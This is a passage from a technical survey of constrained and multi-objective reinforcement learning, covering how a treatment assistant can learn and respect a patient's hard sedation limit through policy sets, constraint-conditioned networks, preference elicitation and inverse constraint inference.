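For a user with a limit, the guarantee starts from the best policy that meets a limit τ hours stricter than hers. The set contains a policy that is at most τ hours worse than that one, and so within her actual limit, and that gives at most τ points less relief. With a tolerance of 1, Anna is sure of at least 3 points, because Mild gives 4 points within the stricter limit of 5 hours. With a tolerance of 2, the best policy within 4 hours is None, so she is not sure of any relief. Once her limit is known, the designer can remove this shortfall by training one more policy for exactly that limit.

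All of this assumes that each search succeeds whenever a suitable policy exists. Röpke and colleagues point out that the search is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In their experiments, they train neural networks to maximise the smallest margin by which a policy beats the chosen point, plus a fraction of the summed margins, but this training can fail. If it missed Mild in the first search, the algorithm would close the whole region and stop with a reported gap of zero. Röpke and colleagues include a procedure that reopens a region when a later search finds a policy inside it, but here there would be no later search.

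The table compares three versions of IPRO, each with a different learning algorithm, against Pareto Conditioned Networks and two methods based on weights (GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning). It shows the average gap, over five runs, between each method's final set and the best front known from all the methods together.

| Task | Objectives | IPRO, three versions | Pareto Conditioned Networks | GPI-LS | Envelope |
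|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine collecting treasure | 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 5.2 | 28.6 |
| Cart collecting ore | 3 | 0.54 to 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Arm reaching for four balls | 4 | 2.84 to 15.02 | 18.95 | 8.5 | 11.41 |

On the submarine task, whose Pareto front has concave regions, the weight-based methods miss policies that IPRO finds. They do slightly better than IPRO on the ore task, which was designed to have no concave regions. IPRO needed more training data than Pareto Conditioned Networks on the submarine task because it learns one policy at a time. The experiments measured how much utility a user could lose by choosing from each set, but the simulated users had utility functions without sudden drops, so the loss to someone with a hard limit could be much larger.

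### Extending a front with constraints

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use weights to start the set and constraints to fill its gaps. Their method, C-MORL, works in four steps:

1. Train several policies, each on its own weighted sum.
2. Choose the policies whose neighbours on the current front are furthest away.
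3. Starting from each of these, improve one objective at a time while keeping the others above a threshold.
4. Add the new policies to the set and return to step 2.

The threshold for each of the other objectives is a fraction β of its most recent value. If *G*ᵢ(π) is the expected return on objective *i* and π′ is the latest policy, step 3 solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; G_l(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i(\pi) \ge \beta\, G_i(\pi') \ \text{ for every } i \ne l$$

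This formula makes sense for positive returns, so suppose the designer scores sedation as alert hours out of 24. The None option has 24 alert hours. With β = 0.7, a step that improves relief must keep at least 16.8 of them, which allows up to 7.2 hours of sedation, so the assistant moves to Mild. With β = 0.9, it can allow only 2.4 hours of sedation, so it stays at None. With β = 0.5, it can allow 12 hours, so it moves directly to Strong.

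The setting of β seems to matter less on robots, whose policies can change gradually. Liu and colleagues tried these three values on a simulated walking robot and found differences far smaller than the variation between runs. But β is unrelated to a user's limit, and the allowed losses compound because each threshold depends on the latest policy. After six steps at β = 0.9, an objective could fall to 53% of its original value.

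Liu and colleagues prove that step 3 yields a Pareto-optimal policy if each threshold is at least as high as the next lower value on the current front. They consider this condition too strict and too computationally demanding to check, so they use β instead. Unlike IPRO, C-MORL therefore gives no bound on what the set is missing. Its advantage is speed, since its running time grows linearly with the number of objectives. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, three of the five competing methods exceeded the 100-hour time limit.

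The main measure in these tests is hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that lie above a chosen reference point and are dominated by at least one policy in the set. C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten tasks. Its lead over the best competitor ranged from under 1% to 18%.

However, C-MORL serves each user the policy with the highest weighted sum for that user's weights. Even if step 3 has found Mild, this rule will never choose it for Anna. To meet users' limits with C-MORL, a designer has to replace the rule with a filter. The problem doesn't show up in the reported utility scores, because they also come from weighted sums.

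### One calculation for every limit

Instead of storing a set of policies, the designer can compute one policy that takes the limit as an input. In a small problem with known probabilities, this can be done exactly even for a daily limit. Let *b* be the hours of sedation that a patient can still accept today, and let *W*ₜ(*x*, *b*) be the highest expected relief from step *t* onwards if her condition is *x* and sedation must stay within *b* whatever happens. If an action gives relief *r*, causes *c* hours of sedation and leads to condition *x*′, then

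$$W_t(x,b) = \max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + W_{t+1}(x',\, b-c)\,\big], \qquad W_t(x,b) = -\infty \ \text{ if } b < 0$$

The designer sets *W* to zero at the end of the day for every non-negative *b*, then works backwards. This is value iteration, a standard way of solving a Markov decision process, with the remaining allowance added to the state. An action that might exceed the allowance has a value of minus infinity, so the policy never chooses it if there is an alternative.

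Suppose the assistant can give one dose in the morning and another in the afternoon. Each dose provides 3 points of relief and causes either 2 or 4 hours of sedation, with equal probability. A single calculation then produces the best plan for every patient.

| Daily limit (hours) | Best plan | Mean relief |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | No dose | 0 |
| 4 to just under 6 | One dose | 3 |
| 6 to just under 8 | A morning dose, then another only if the first caused 2 hours | 4.5 |
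| 8 or more | Two doses | 6 |

Anna's plan never exceeds 6 hours, and a patient with a different limit starts from a different value of *b*. The method has two drawbacks. The table grows quickly, since tracking one allowance in quarter-hours up to 10 hours multiplies the number of states by 41, and tracking two multiplies it by 1,681. The designer also has to know every possible outcome of each action. If a dose occasionally causes 7 hours of sedation and nobody has seen this happen, the table will wrongly permit that dose.

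Average limits don't fit this calculation, because they depend on other days too, but researchers have trained neural networks to take them as input.

### Networks that take the limit as an input

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that receives both the state and a limit ε on expected cost. They collect data under a few limits and estimate what would happen under others. To do this, they assume that the long-run reward or cost of an action *a* in state *s* splits into two parts:

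$$Q(s,a \mid \epsilon) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(\epsilon)$$

The vector ψ describes the state and action, and *z* describes the effect of the limit. The network learns ψ and *z* from the training limits, then uses *z* to estimate values for new limits. For each limit, the algorithm calculates an ideal policy that gives more probability to actions with high reward and low cost, and trains the actual policy to imitate it.

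Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's expected cost can exceed a limit not seen in training. Besides the assumptions above, the bound requires that *z* be close to a polynomial function of the limit and that the training limits be evenly spaced. It holds with a chosen level of confidence and shrinks as the number of training limits grows.

They trained simulated robots with limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them with limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. For comparison, they tried two versions of each of two alternatives: training ordinary constrained methods with the limit added to the state, and blending the actions of two policies trained for fixed limits. The table shows the average cost in excess of the limit, for limits not used in training, with the better version of each alternative.

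| Task | Yao and colleagues | Limit added to the state | Blended policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving in a circle | 0.83 | 3.53 | 3.40 |
| Car moving in a circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone flying in a circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 0.21 |
| Drone flying forwards | 0.33 | 9.96 | 11.18 |
| Four-legged robot running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

An ordinary agent that is only given the limit performs badly. The new method does much better, but its average excess is above zero in every task. A mean excess of 0.33 could come from many tiny breaches or from an excess of 3.3 in one episode out of ten. Blending was safer than the new method in two tasks, and on the four-legged robot it earned only about 8% less reward, so a user who puts the limit first would choose it there. On the circling drone, blending reduced the reward by almost half.

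Most later methods learn from recorded data, so the agent need not break limits while it learns. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains several policies before the limit is known. Once the limit is set, the agent looks at the action each policy would take in the current state and, among those that satisfy the limit, picks the one with the highest predicted future reward. This method behaved safely on a larger share of 38 test tasks than earlier methods did. The paper also reports that earlier methods had trouble even with limits that were known in advance, possibly because of errors in their value estimates or unstable multipliers.

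Another approach treats decision-making as prediction. A network learns from recorded episodes which action tends to follow, given the recent history, the reward still to come and the cost still to come. After training, the designer sets a target reward and a cost allowance, then subtracts each step's reward and cost from them. The allowance shrinks during the day, like *b* in the table calculation. But the network only imitates recorded days with similar numbers, and nothing prevents it from choosing an action that might exceed the allowance. If the designer asks for 10 points of relief within 6 hours, which none of the three treatments can provide, the network may choose a treatment for its relief and break the limit.

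*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cost penalty that adjusts itself during training, and reports a better balance of reward and cost than earlier methods across different limits. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) study several limits at once. They divide each total cost by its limit and take the largest ratio, so exceeding any one limit counts as a failure. An existing model of this kind far exceeded its limits when given new combinations of them. A version with a more efficient network did better, but still did not meet all the limits when several changed together.

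Ni and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the target reward, since different limits may require different targets. In their model, a separate network for each limit predicts the reward achievable within it, and another network weights these predictions. They report that the model generalises better to new combinations of limits than earlier methods do.

### Changing preferences during an episode

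Preferences may also change partway through an episode. Suppose one policy causes 5 hours of sedation in the morning and none in the afternoon, and another causes none in the morning and 5 hours in the afternoon. Each policy respects Anna's limit on its own, but if she starts with the first and switches to the second at noon, she gets 10 hours of sedation.

*Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy*, a 2026 workshop paper by Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues, argues that this is a general weakness of constrained multi-objective methods, including that of Gu and colleagues. Those methods show that a policy with fixed weights meets its limits in the states it normally reaches, but an agent that switches weights may enter states that the new policy rarely or never visited in training. For example, a cautious driving policy may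 never have approached an obstacle at the speed a faster policy reaches. Al Ozaibi and colleagues also see a drawback in requiring every set of weights to be safe for a whole episode, since this rejects weights that would be safe in most places.

They propose an agent with two levels. Every five steps, the upper level looks at the state and draws a new set of weights at random. The lower level then acts to maximise the rewards with those weights and knows nothing about the limits. The upper level learns which weights to draw from a score *J*, equal to the task reward minus a multiplier times the cost above its limit. It also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In theory, the best probability for a set of weights *z* in state *s* is

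$$\omega(z \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(J(s,z)/\alpha\big)$$

where α is the strength of the bonus. In open space many weights have similar scores, so the agent draws from a wide range. Near an obstacle, weights that neglect collisions score much lower. With α = 2, a set of weights that scores 20 points below another is about 22,000 times less likely. Its probability never reaches zero, though, so the method discourages unsafe weights without excluding them.

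The experiment used one simulated environment, in which a point moves along a corridor with slowly drifting obstacles in the middle. The limit was an average of two collisions per episode. Al Ozaibi and colleagues trained the lower level first, then both levels together, and imposed the limit only in the last stage, with the lower level frozen. Collisions often exceeded the limit in the earlier stages. In the last stage, average collisions fell below the limit and stayed there, but the agent reached fewer goals. In one example they show, the upper level gives collisions more weight before an obstacle and less after it.

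This evidence is weak because the reward and collision curves come from three training runs, and the experiment compares two strengths of the variety bonus without testing any other method. It therefore doesn't show that switching between policies with fixed weights causes breaches in this environment, or that the new method is better. Al Ozaibi and colleagues call the work preliminary. They note that the upper level may partly be correcting the lower level's driving rather than choosing among real compromises, and they leave open how to define constraint satisfaction when the weights change.

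The upper level also chooses the weights itself, so the method doesn't yet let a user change her mind. The remaining allowance, *b*, makes this possible for a daily limit. If the assistant carries *b* over whenever Anna changes her priorities, and only takes actions from which it can still stay within *b*, her total stays within 6 hours however often she switches. She can also lower the limit at noon, as long as the morning's sedation plus any that is still unavoidable fits within the new limit.

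## What a user's statements and comparisons reveal about a limit

Every method described so far needs Anna's limit as a number, either before training or when someone picks a policy for her. The assistant can ask her for the number, ask which of two treatments she prefers, or ask whether she would accept a particular treatment. If two users with different limits would answer all of its questions the same way, the assistant cannot tell from the answers which of the two limits a user has.

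### Asking for the number

Anna can name a useful number only if she and the assistant mean the same thing by it. She has to know whether an hour of dozing counts as sedation, whether the limit covers each day or an average, and whether a small chance of exceeding it counts as a violation. A patient who has never taken a sedative may not know what 6 hours of sedation is like. Hayes and colleagues point out that people often cannot put their preferences into a single formula.

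People also give numbers that contradict their other answers. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes a vaccination programme that would save 1,000 children from an epidemic but kill 100. Participants said whether they would start the programme, then gave the largest number of vaccine deaths at which they would still start it. They answered eight questions of this type. Of the 63 participants, two contradicted themselves on more than half of the questions, and the rest did so on 8% of theirs. A designer can run the same check on Anna by having the assistant describe days with 5.5 and 6.5 hours of sedation after she says 6 hours, and ask whether she would accept each one.

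### Whether a declared refusal holds

If Anna says "never more than 6 hours", the designer should check the "never" as well as the number. Psychologists have studied absolute refusals under the names "protected values" and "sacred values". *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) describes values that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones, and argues that these values express rules about actions rather than about consequences. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members must not weigh it against ordinary goods.

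Baron and Leshner tested how firm such refusals are. They read 50 students 13 situations, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and asked whether great enough benefits could make each one acceptable. The students said no in 57% of cases. When the interviewer asked them to look for exceptions, they found one for about half of their refusals but withdrew only about 10% of all their refusals.

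In a later experiment, some participants had to look for exceptions to half of their eight items. Absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the others. But the instructions suggested that people might be able to imagine a great enough benefit if they tried, so some participants may just have been complying.

Another experiment varied the risk. Participants decided whether to approve a new kind of wheat that might, for example, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries but might also make a wild plant extinct. For each pair of benefit and harm, they also said whether they would accept any chance of the harm. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

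| Probability of harm | No absolute refusal | Absolute refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Even people who had ruled out any harm approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the risk was small enough. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but add that participants may have treated very low probabilities as zero. If Anna is like these participants, she would accept a tiny chance of a day above 6 hours, so the assistant should ask separately what probability she would accept.

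The evidence on whether wording changes people's refusals is mixed. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade they had found outrageous once someone presents it as routine or tragic. But in the experiments in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, wording had no effect on people with strong protected values, though it clearly affected people with few. In a survey on markets for human organs and babies, recounted in the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*, 60% of respondents remained opposed even if the poor had vouchers or a high guaranteed income, or if every other method had failed. Some refusals are evidently firm, so a designer should not assume that every "never" is an exaggeration.

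Most of this research concerns public policy and morality, and many of the participants were students. Anna's limit concerns her own body. It also depends on the amount, since she accepts 5 hours and refuses 10, whereas people with protected values tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. The findings therefore apply more to her "never" than to her 6 hours.

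Baron and Leshner suggest measuring how people trade small amounts and extrapolating to larger ones, but they leave open whether people would accept the result. The result would be wrong for Anna. She does not mind the first 6 hours at all, so extrapolating from them would imply that she does not mind 10 hours either and lead to a recommendation of Strong.

They also recommend challenging refusals, because they think people's considered values are what should count. But a company that judges its assistant by how much pain it relieves has an incentive to keep challenging Anna until she gives in. She might then change her answer out of fatigue, without having reconsidered it.

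### Comparisons and the missing zero point

The assistant can avoid asking for numbers by describing two days of treatment and asking Anna which she would rather have. The usual way to interpret such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option *x* a score *U*(*x*) and assumes that the probability of choosing *A* over *B* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)} + e^{U(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(A)-U(B))}}$$

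If two options have equal scores, the user chooses each half the time. If *A* scores 2 points more than the other option, she chooses it 88% of the time. The program looks for the scores that make her recorded answers most probable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that this model of choice is the most common one for learning rewards from preferences.

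The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged. Suppose the designer wants a score of zero to separate the treatments Anna accepts from those she refuses.

| Scores | None | Mild | Strong | Treatments at or above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's utilities | 0 | 4 | −1 | None, Mild |
| Plus 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 | None, Mild, Strong |
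| Minus 2 | −2 | 2 | −3 | Mild |

With any of these three sets of scores, Anna chooses Mild over None 98% of the time and None over Strong 73% of the time. More comparisons would improve the estimates of the gaps between scores, but they would never show which set is right.

A large gap isn't evidence of a refusal either. The gap between Mild and None is 4 points and the gap between None and Strong is only 1, yet Anna accepts None and refuses Strong. If she rejected Strong in every comparison, the best-fitting gap would grow without bound, but this would also happen with two acceptable treatments if one were so plainly better that she always chose it.

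### Safe and unsafe labels

The assistant can find the missing zero point by asking about one option at a time. Suppose Anna labels each day of treatment as safe, meaning that she would accept it, or unsafe. The program then learns a cost score *C*(*x*) from the rule

$$P(x \text{ is labelled unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x)}}$$

Adding a constant to an option's cost changes its chance of being labelled unsafe. The chance is 50% at a cost of 0 and 99% at a cost of 5. The labels therefore fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

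*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a method for training language models, collects both comparisons and direct statements about safety. People judge which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. They also label each response as safe or unsafe. If they gave only one overall verdict, a very helpful but dangerous response might win, and the verdict would not show how much the danger had counted against it.

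Comparisons and labels reveal different parts of the cost. Suppose a day with *h* hours of sedation has cost *a*(*h* − *m*), where *m* is the limit and *a* measures how sharply Anna's answers change around it. A day with 10 hours and a day with 5 hours differ in cost by 5*a* whatever the limit is, so comparing days by their sedation can reveal *a* but not *m*. The program needs labels to estimate *m*.

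Labels for the existing treatments leave a wide range. If Anna accepts Mild and refuses Strong, her limit is at least 5 hours and less than 10. The assistant can halve this range by asking whether she would accept a day with 7.5 hours, and five questions of this kind narrow it to less than 10 minutes. But if she accepts the 7.5-hour day by mistake, all the remaining questions are about longer days, and the estimate ends up at 7.5 hours or more. The early questions are therefore worth repeating, perhaps on another day.

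### Two users who give the same answers

Labels and comparisons can also leave it unclear whether a limit is hard. Another patient, Eva, dislikes long sedation as much as Anna does, but she has no hard limit. Her utility is the relief minus 3 points for each hour above 6:

$$u_{\text{Eva}} = r - 3\,\max(0,\, s-6)$$

| Option | Relief | Sedation (hours) | Anna's utility | Eva's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
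| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Strong | 10 | 10 | −1 | −2 |
| New option | 100 | 7 | −1 | 97 |

Both patients rank the existing treatments in the order Mild, None, Strong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Eva would choose None over Strong slightly more often than Anna, because the two treatments' scores differ by 2 points for Eva and 1 for Anna. But the score of −1 for a breach was arbitrary. If it were −2, Anna and Eva would have identical scores for all three treatments, and we could not tell the patients apart from any number of comparisons among those treatments. Labels might not help either, since Eva could well call Strong unacceptable because she finds it worse than no treatment.

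The new option separates them, because Eva wants it and Anna refuses it. More generally, suppose a user subtracts *k* points for each hour above 6. She prefers an option with *r* points of relief and *s* hours of sedation to Mild if

$$k < \frac{r-4}{s-6}$$

Anna's choice of Mild over the new option therefore rules out every penalty below 96 points an hour. If the option had 6.5 hours of sedation instead of 7, her choice would rule out every penalty below 192. The most informative options offer a large benefit and exceed the limit only slightly.

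However, no finite set of such answers can prove that the limit is hard, because a steep enough penalty would always produce the same answers. The difference may not matter in practice. If no treatment gives more than 20 points of relief, and every treatment over the limit exceeds it by at least half an hour, then a penalty above 32 points an hour leads to the same choice as a hard limit. This holds only for treatments with fixed results; if a treatment only rarely exceeds the limit, the penalty has to be much larger.

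The assistant should therefore find the limit first and then test whether it is hard. To find the limit, the assistant should vary the hours of sedation while keeping the relief high. If it offers only 2 points of relief with 7 hours of sedation, a patient may refuse because she prefers Mild, even if 7 hours is within her limit. To test hardness, the assistant should keep the hours just above the apparent limit and increase the relief.

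These questions are also the hardest to answer reliably. No treatment gives 100 points of relief, and people find it easier to choose among real alternatives than imaginary ones. Baron and Leshner's participants also gave up some of their refusals when the offers were extreme. If Anna accepts the new option, she may never have had a hard limit, or the size of the offer may have swayed her for the moment. The assistant should ask again later before it relaxes her limit.

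### Interactive elicitation

Several methods in multi-objective reinforcement learning ask the user questions, but they are mostly designed to find weights. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) train a simulated household robot whose policy takes the weights of its objectives as an input. They infer each user's weights from comparisons, written instructions or demonstrations. As is common in the field, they assume that a weighted sum describes the user's preferences and that these preferences stay constant. In the Bradley-Terry model, each option's score is therefore this weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1.

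Users may also compare groups of runs, where each group comes from one set of weights. Differences between groups are easier to see than differences between single runs, and Hwang and colleagues found group comparisons 17.8% more effective in tests with people.

No weights fit Anna's answers, because no weighted sum ranks Mild first. If she makes each of the three possible comparisons once, the best-fitting weights are about 0.41 for relief and 0.59 for sedation. Mild then scores −1.3 and Strong −1.8, so the assistant chooses None and leaves her in pain. The fitted model gives her only a 21% chance of choosing Mild over None, so her choice of Mild looks like a mistake. A designer who looked only at the weights would conclude that Anna dislikes sedation more than she values relief, so it is better to also check how well the weights predict her answers.

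A smooth curve could fit all three answers, but it would not drop suddenly at 6 hours. If Anna has seen no options between 5 and 10 hours, the curve may fall gradually over that range and give a good score to a day with 6.5 hours of sedation and a lot of relief.

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), users compare runs under a weighting that the program supplies. Anna might have to say which day is better if relief counts for 30% and sedation for 70%. Her answers would help the program learn to score relief and sedation, but she would have to ignore her own limit to give them.

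In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), the user picks a favourite from the current set of policies in each round, and the program then searches only for policies that improve on it within certain bounds. The user doesn't have to describe her preferences in a formula. In tests, this method tended to find the preferred policy faster than methods that don't ask the user questions, but an artificial function stood in for the user, so the tests don't show how people with firm refusals would respond. Anna's favourite doesn't show which of the other policies she would refuse. If every policy in the first set caused more than 6 hours of sedation, she would have to pick one that is unacceptable to her, unless the program let her reject them all.

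### Answering "incomparable"

Comparisons usually force the user to choose, or at most allow a tie. Drago and colleagues add a fourth answer, "incomparable", for cases where neither option is clearly better and they are not equally good. They say a user may give this answer because they lack information or find the question ambiguous, or because the objectives really conflict. Their model covers only conflicts between objectives. They object to the common practice of discarding "incomparable" answers, because these show where the objectives conflict.

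In their model, each option has a separate utility for each objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts by which option *A* beats option *B* on each. The four answers then have these scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Prefer *A* | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Prefer *B* | −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | κ\|δ₁ − δ₂\| + β |

The probability of an answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score. α and β describe the user's general tendency to call options equal or incomparable, and κ describes how strongly she reacts to conflict. With more than two objectives, a measure of the spread of the differences replaces |δ₁ − δ₂|. With one objective and only the first two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

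For example, suppose α = 1, β = 0 and κ = 0.4, and utility is measured in points of relief and negative hours of sedation. Strong gives 6 more points of relief than Mild but 5 more hours of sedation, so the user calls them incomparable 94% of the time. Mild gives 3 more points of relief and 2 fewer hours of sedation than a poor treatment with 1 point of relief and 7 hours of sedation, and the user prefers Mild 74% of the time.

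The fourth answer, incomparability, makes learning harder. Training minimises a loss that is high when the model gives recorded answers a low probability. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), any low point that training reaches is the lowest one. Drago and colleagues set three basic requirements for a model's most likely answer: it should be a clear preference when one option is far better on everything, indifference when the two are equal, and incomparability when each is far better on something. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss.

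In the example above, if the user answers "incomparable", the loss is 0.04 whether *A* is 6 points better on relief and 6 worse on sedation or the reverse. Halfway between these, where the two options are equal, the loss is 1.74. The loss therefore has two separate low points, and because the answer doesn't indicate which is correct, training can settle at the wrong one.

If the program finds the lowest point, the bound on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* with *N* comparisons. If it finds only a local low point, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove, proportional to how often users answer "incomparable". Drago and colleagues give an efficient way to find the lowest point for two objectives but leave the problem open for three.

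A program could predict every answer perfectly without fully identifying the user's utilities. If these are weighted sums of known features and the comparisons are varied enough, as Drago and colleagues assume, the program can recover the sum of the objectives exactly, but the conflict between them only up to an unknown scale. With two objectives, it also can't determine which is which. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit equally well. In the table, the second set of utilities halves the conflict between relief and sedation, but if κ doubles, it predicts exactly the same answers as the first set.

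| Treatment | True utilities (relief, sedation) | Equally good fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mild | (4, −5) | (1.75, −2.75) |
| Strong | (10, −10) | (5, −5) |

A designer who applied Anna's 6-hour limit to the learned sedation score would allow Strong, because Strong appears to cause only 5 hours of sedation on that score. The limit should apply to measured hours. If the program can learn about a quantity only from people's judgments, it needs safety labels on the same learned scale.

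Drago and colleagues also show that, with two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, though part of the true front may be missing. They call their identification results vacuous beyond three objectives. These guarantees also rely on weighted sums, which never select Mild. The work is mainly mathematical, with a small grid-world illustration, so how people would use the fourth answer is still unknown.

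### Refusing one option

Allowing the answer "incomparable" does not reveal Anna's limit, because that answer describes a pair of options and a refusal describes a single one. Anna can easily choose between Mild and Strong, yet she will not take Strong. Another patient may be unable to choose between them but willing to take either. The model still depends only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to every option's utilities leaves all its predictions unchanged.

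In practice, users may confuse the two answers. Suppose the assistant asks Anna to choose between a day with 8 hours of sedation and one with 12 hours and more relief. She refuses both, and if the only way to avoid choosing is a button marked "incomparable", she will probably press it. The program would then infer a conflict between relief and sedation and would not learn that both days are unacceptable. The option to skip a question, which Hwang and colleagues provide for pairs that look alike, would lose the same information. So would the single label that Mu and colleagues use for both indifference and uncertainty.

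Tetlock and colleagues describe another reason for declining to compare. Apples and oranges are hard to compare, but people do it in the supermarket without shame. Putting a price on a friendship or a child is different, because doing so betrays the relationship. In their words, "To compare is to destroy". A parent who has to stay alert for a small child may likewise refuse to consider how much relief would justify a day of heavy sedation, and a program that records this as difficulty in deciding has mistaken the parent's reason for not answering.

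The assistant can avoid the confusion by first asking about each treatment separately, then comparing only those the patient accepts. Anna would accept None and Mild, refuse Strong, and choose Mild over None. These four answers are enough to give her the right treatment today, although her sedation limit could still be anywhere from 5 hours to just under 10. If a treatment with 7 hours of sedation becomes available, the assistant has to ask her whether she would accept it.

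## Inferring limits from demonstrations and from many users

Questions take up Anna's time, and she may answer them badly. Suppose instead that she managed her own medication for three months before the assistant arrived, and kept a diary. She took Mild every day, although she had Strong at home and knew it would give her 6 more points of relief. If she wants relief, something must have stopped her from taking Strong.

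Inverse constrained reinforcement learning turns this reasoning into an algorithm. A program observes a demonstrator, looks for actions that would have earned more reward than the ones taken, and infers that a constraint forbids them. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that without such a constraint, the demonstrator could have done better, which contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. Anna never took None either, but None gives no relief, so she had a reason to avoid it even without a constraint.

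### From passed-up rewards to a constraint

An early version comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Given a model of the environment and the demonstrator's reward, their program searches for the constraints that make the observed behaviour most likely. It assumes that the demonstrator picks each allowed option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its reward. With relief as the reward, Anna's diary gives these figures:

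| Forbidden treatments | Chance that Anna takes Mild on a given day |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.25% |
| Strong | 98.2% |
| Strong and None | 100% |

Forbidding Strong makes each day in the diary almost 400 times more likely. Forbidding None as well raises the likelihood by less than 2%, but that is still an increase, so a program that only maximised likelihood would forbid everything Anna never did. Methods of this kind therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour well.

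When there are too many options to test one by one, a neural network can learn a cost *c* for every state and action. Let *r* be the known reward, π_E the demonstrator's policy and *J*(π, *f*) the expected total of *f* under policy π. The program then solves

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c)\;-\;J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)$$

This takes three nested loops:

1. The innermost loop trains a policy π to earn as much as possible from the reward minus λ times the cost.
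2. The middle loop adjusts the multiplier λ, as in Lagrangian training.
3. The outer loop raises the cost of what the trained policy does more often than the demonstrator, and lowers the cost of what the demonstrator does more often.

The difference between the two totals reaches zero when no policy scores higher than the demonstrator. At first nothing has a cost, so the trained policy takes Strong and the difference is 4 − 10 = −6. Once Strong has a cost of 1 and λ is at least 6, Strong scores no more than Mild and the difference is zero.

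*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar et al.) developed the standard method for learning constraints from demonstrations and reported that the learned constraints also work for new agents. But the method's training loops depend on one another, so a badly trained policy distorts the Lagrange multiplier and the learned cost function.

### Whether the program needs a separate constraint

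Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the middle loop is unnecessary. If the program may learn any non-negative multiple of a cost, it can learn λ*c* directly:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi_E,\, r-c)\;-\;J(\pi,\, r-c)$$

This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, except that *r* is given and the program learns only a correction to it.

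Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of a certain range of positions. The basic version violated the constraint in fewer episodes than Malik and colleagues' method, and on average it earned at least as much reward before the first violation. A version with three changes to stabilise training earned significantly more. But the two methods also used different algorithms to train the policy, and results varied widely between runs, so they do not claim that the simpler approach is always better.

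Yue and colleagues agree that the simpler approach learns faster. They prove upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs, and the simpler one's bound is (1 − γ)² times the other's, or 1/10,000 of it when γ is 0.99. But they object that the learned correction may fail on new tasks, because it only had to be large enough to explain Anna's past choices. Suppose the program has learned to subtract 6.5 points from Strong, which then scores 3.5 and loses to Mild. If a new version of Strong gives 12 points of relief for the same 10 hours of sedation, it scores 5.5 and the assistant chooses it. A constraint that forbids Strong would exclude the new version at any level of relief.

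They tested this in four small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden cells. Reaching the goal earned 1 point in the worlds used for learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in the corresponding test worlds. The agent's moves also went astray twice as often in the test worlds. The agent entered forbidden cells in the test worlds when it used the learned corrections. When the learned costs were enforced as constraints instead, it came to avoid those cells and earned as much as the expert.

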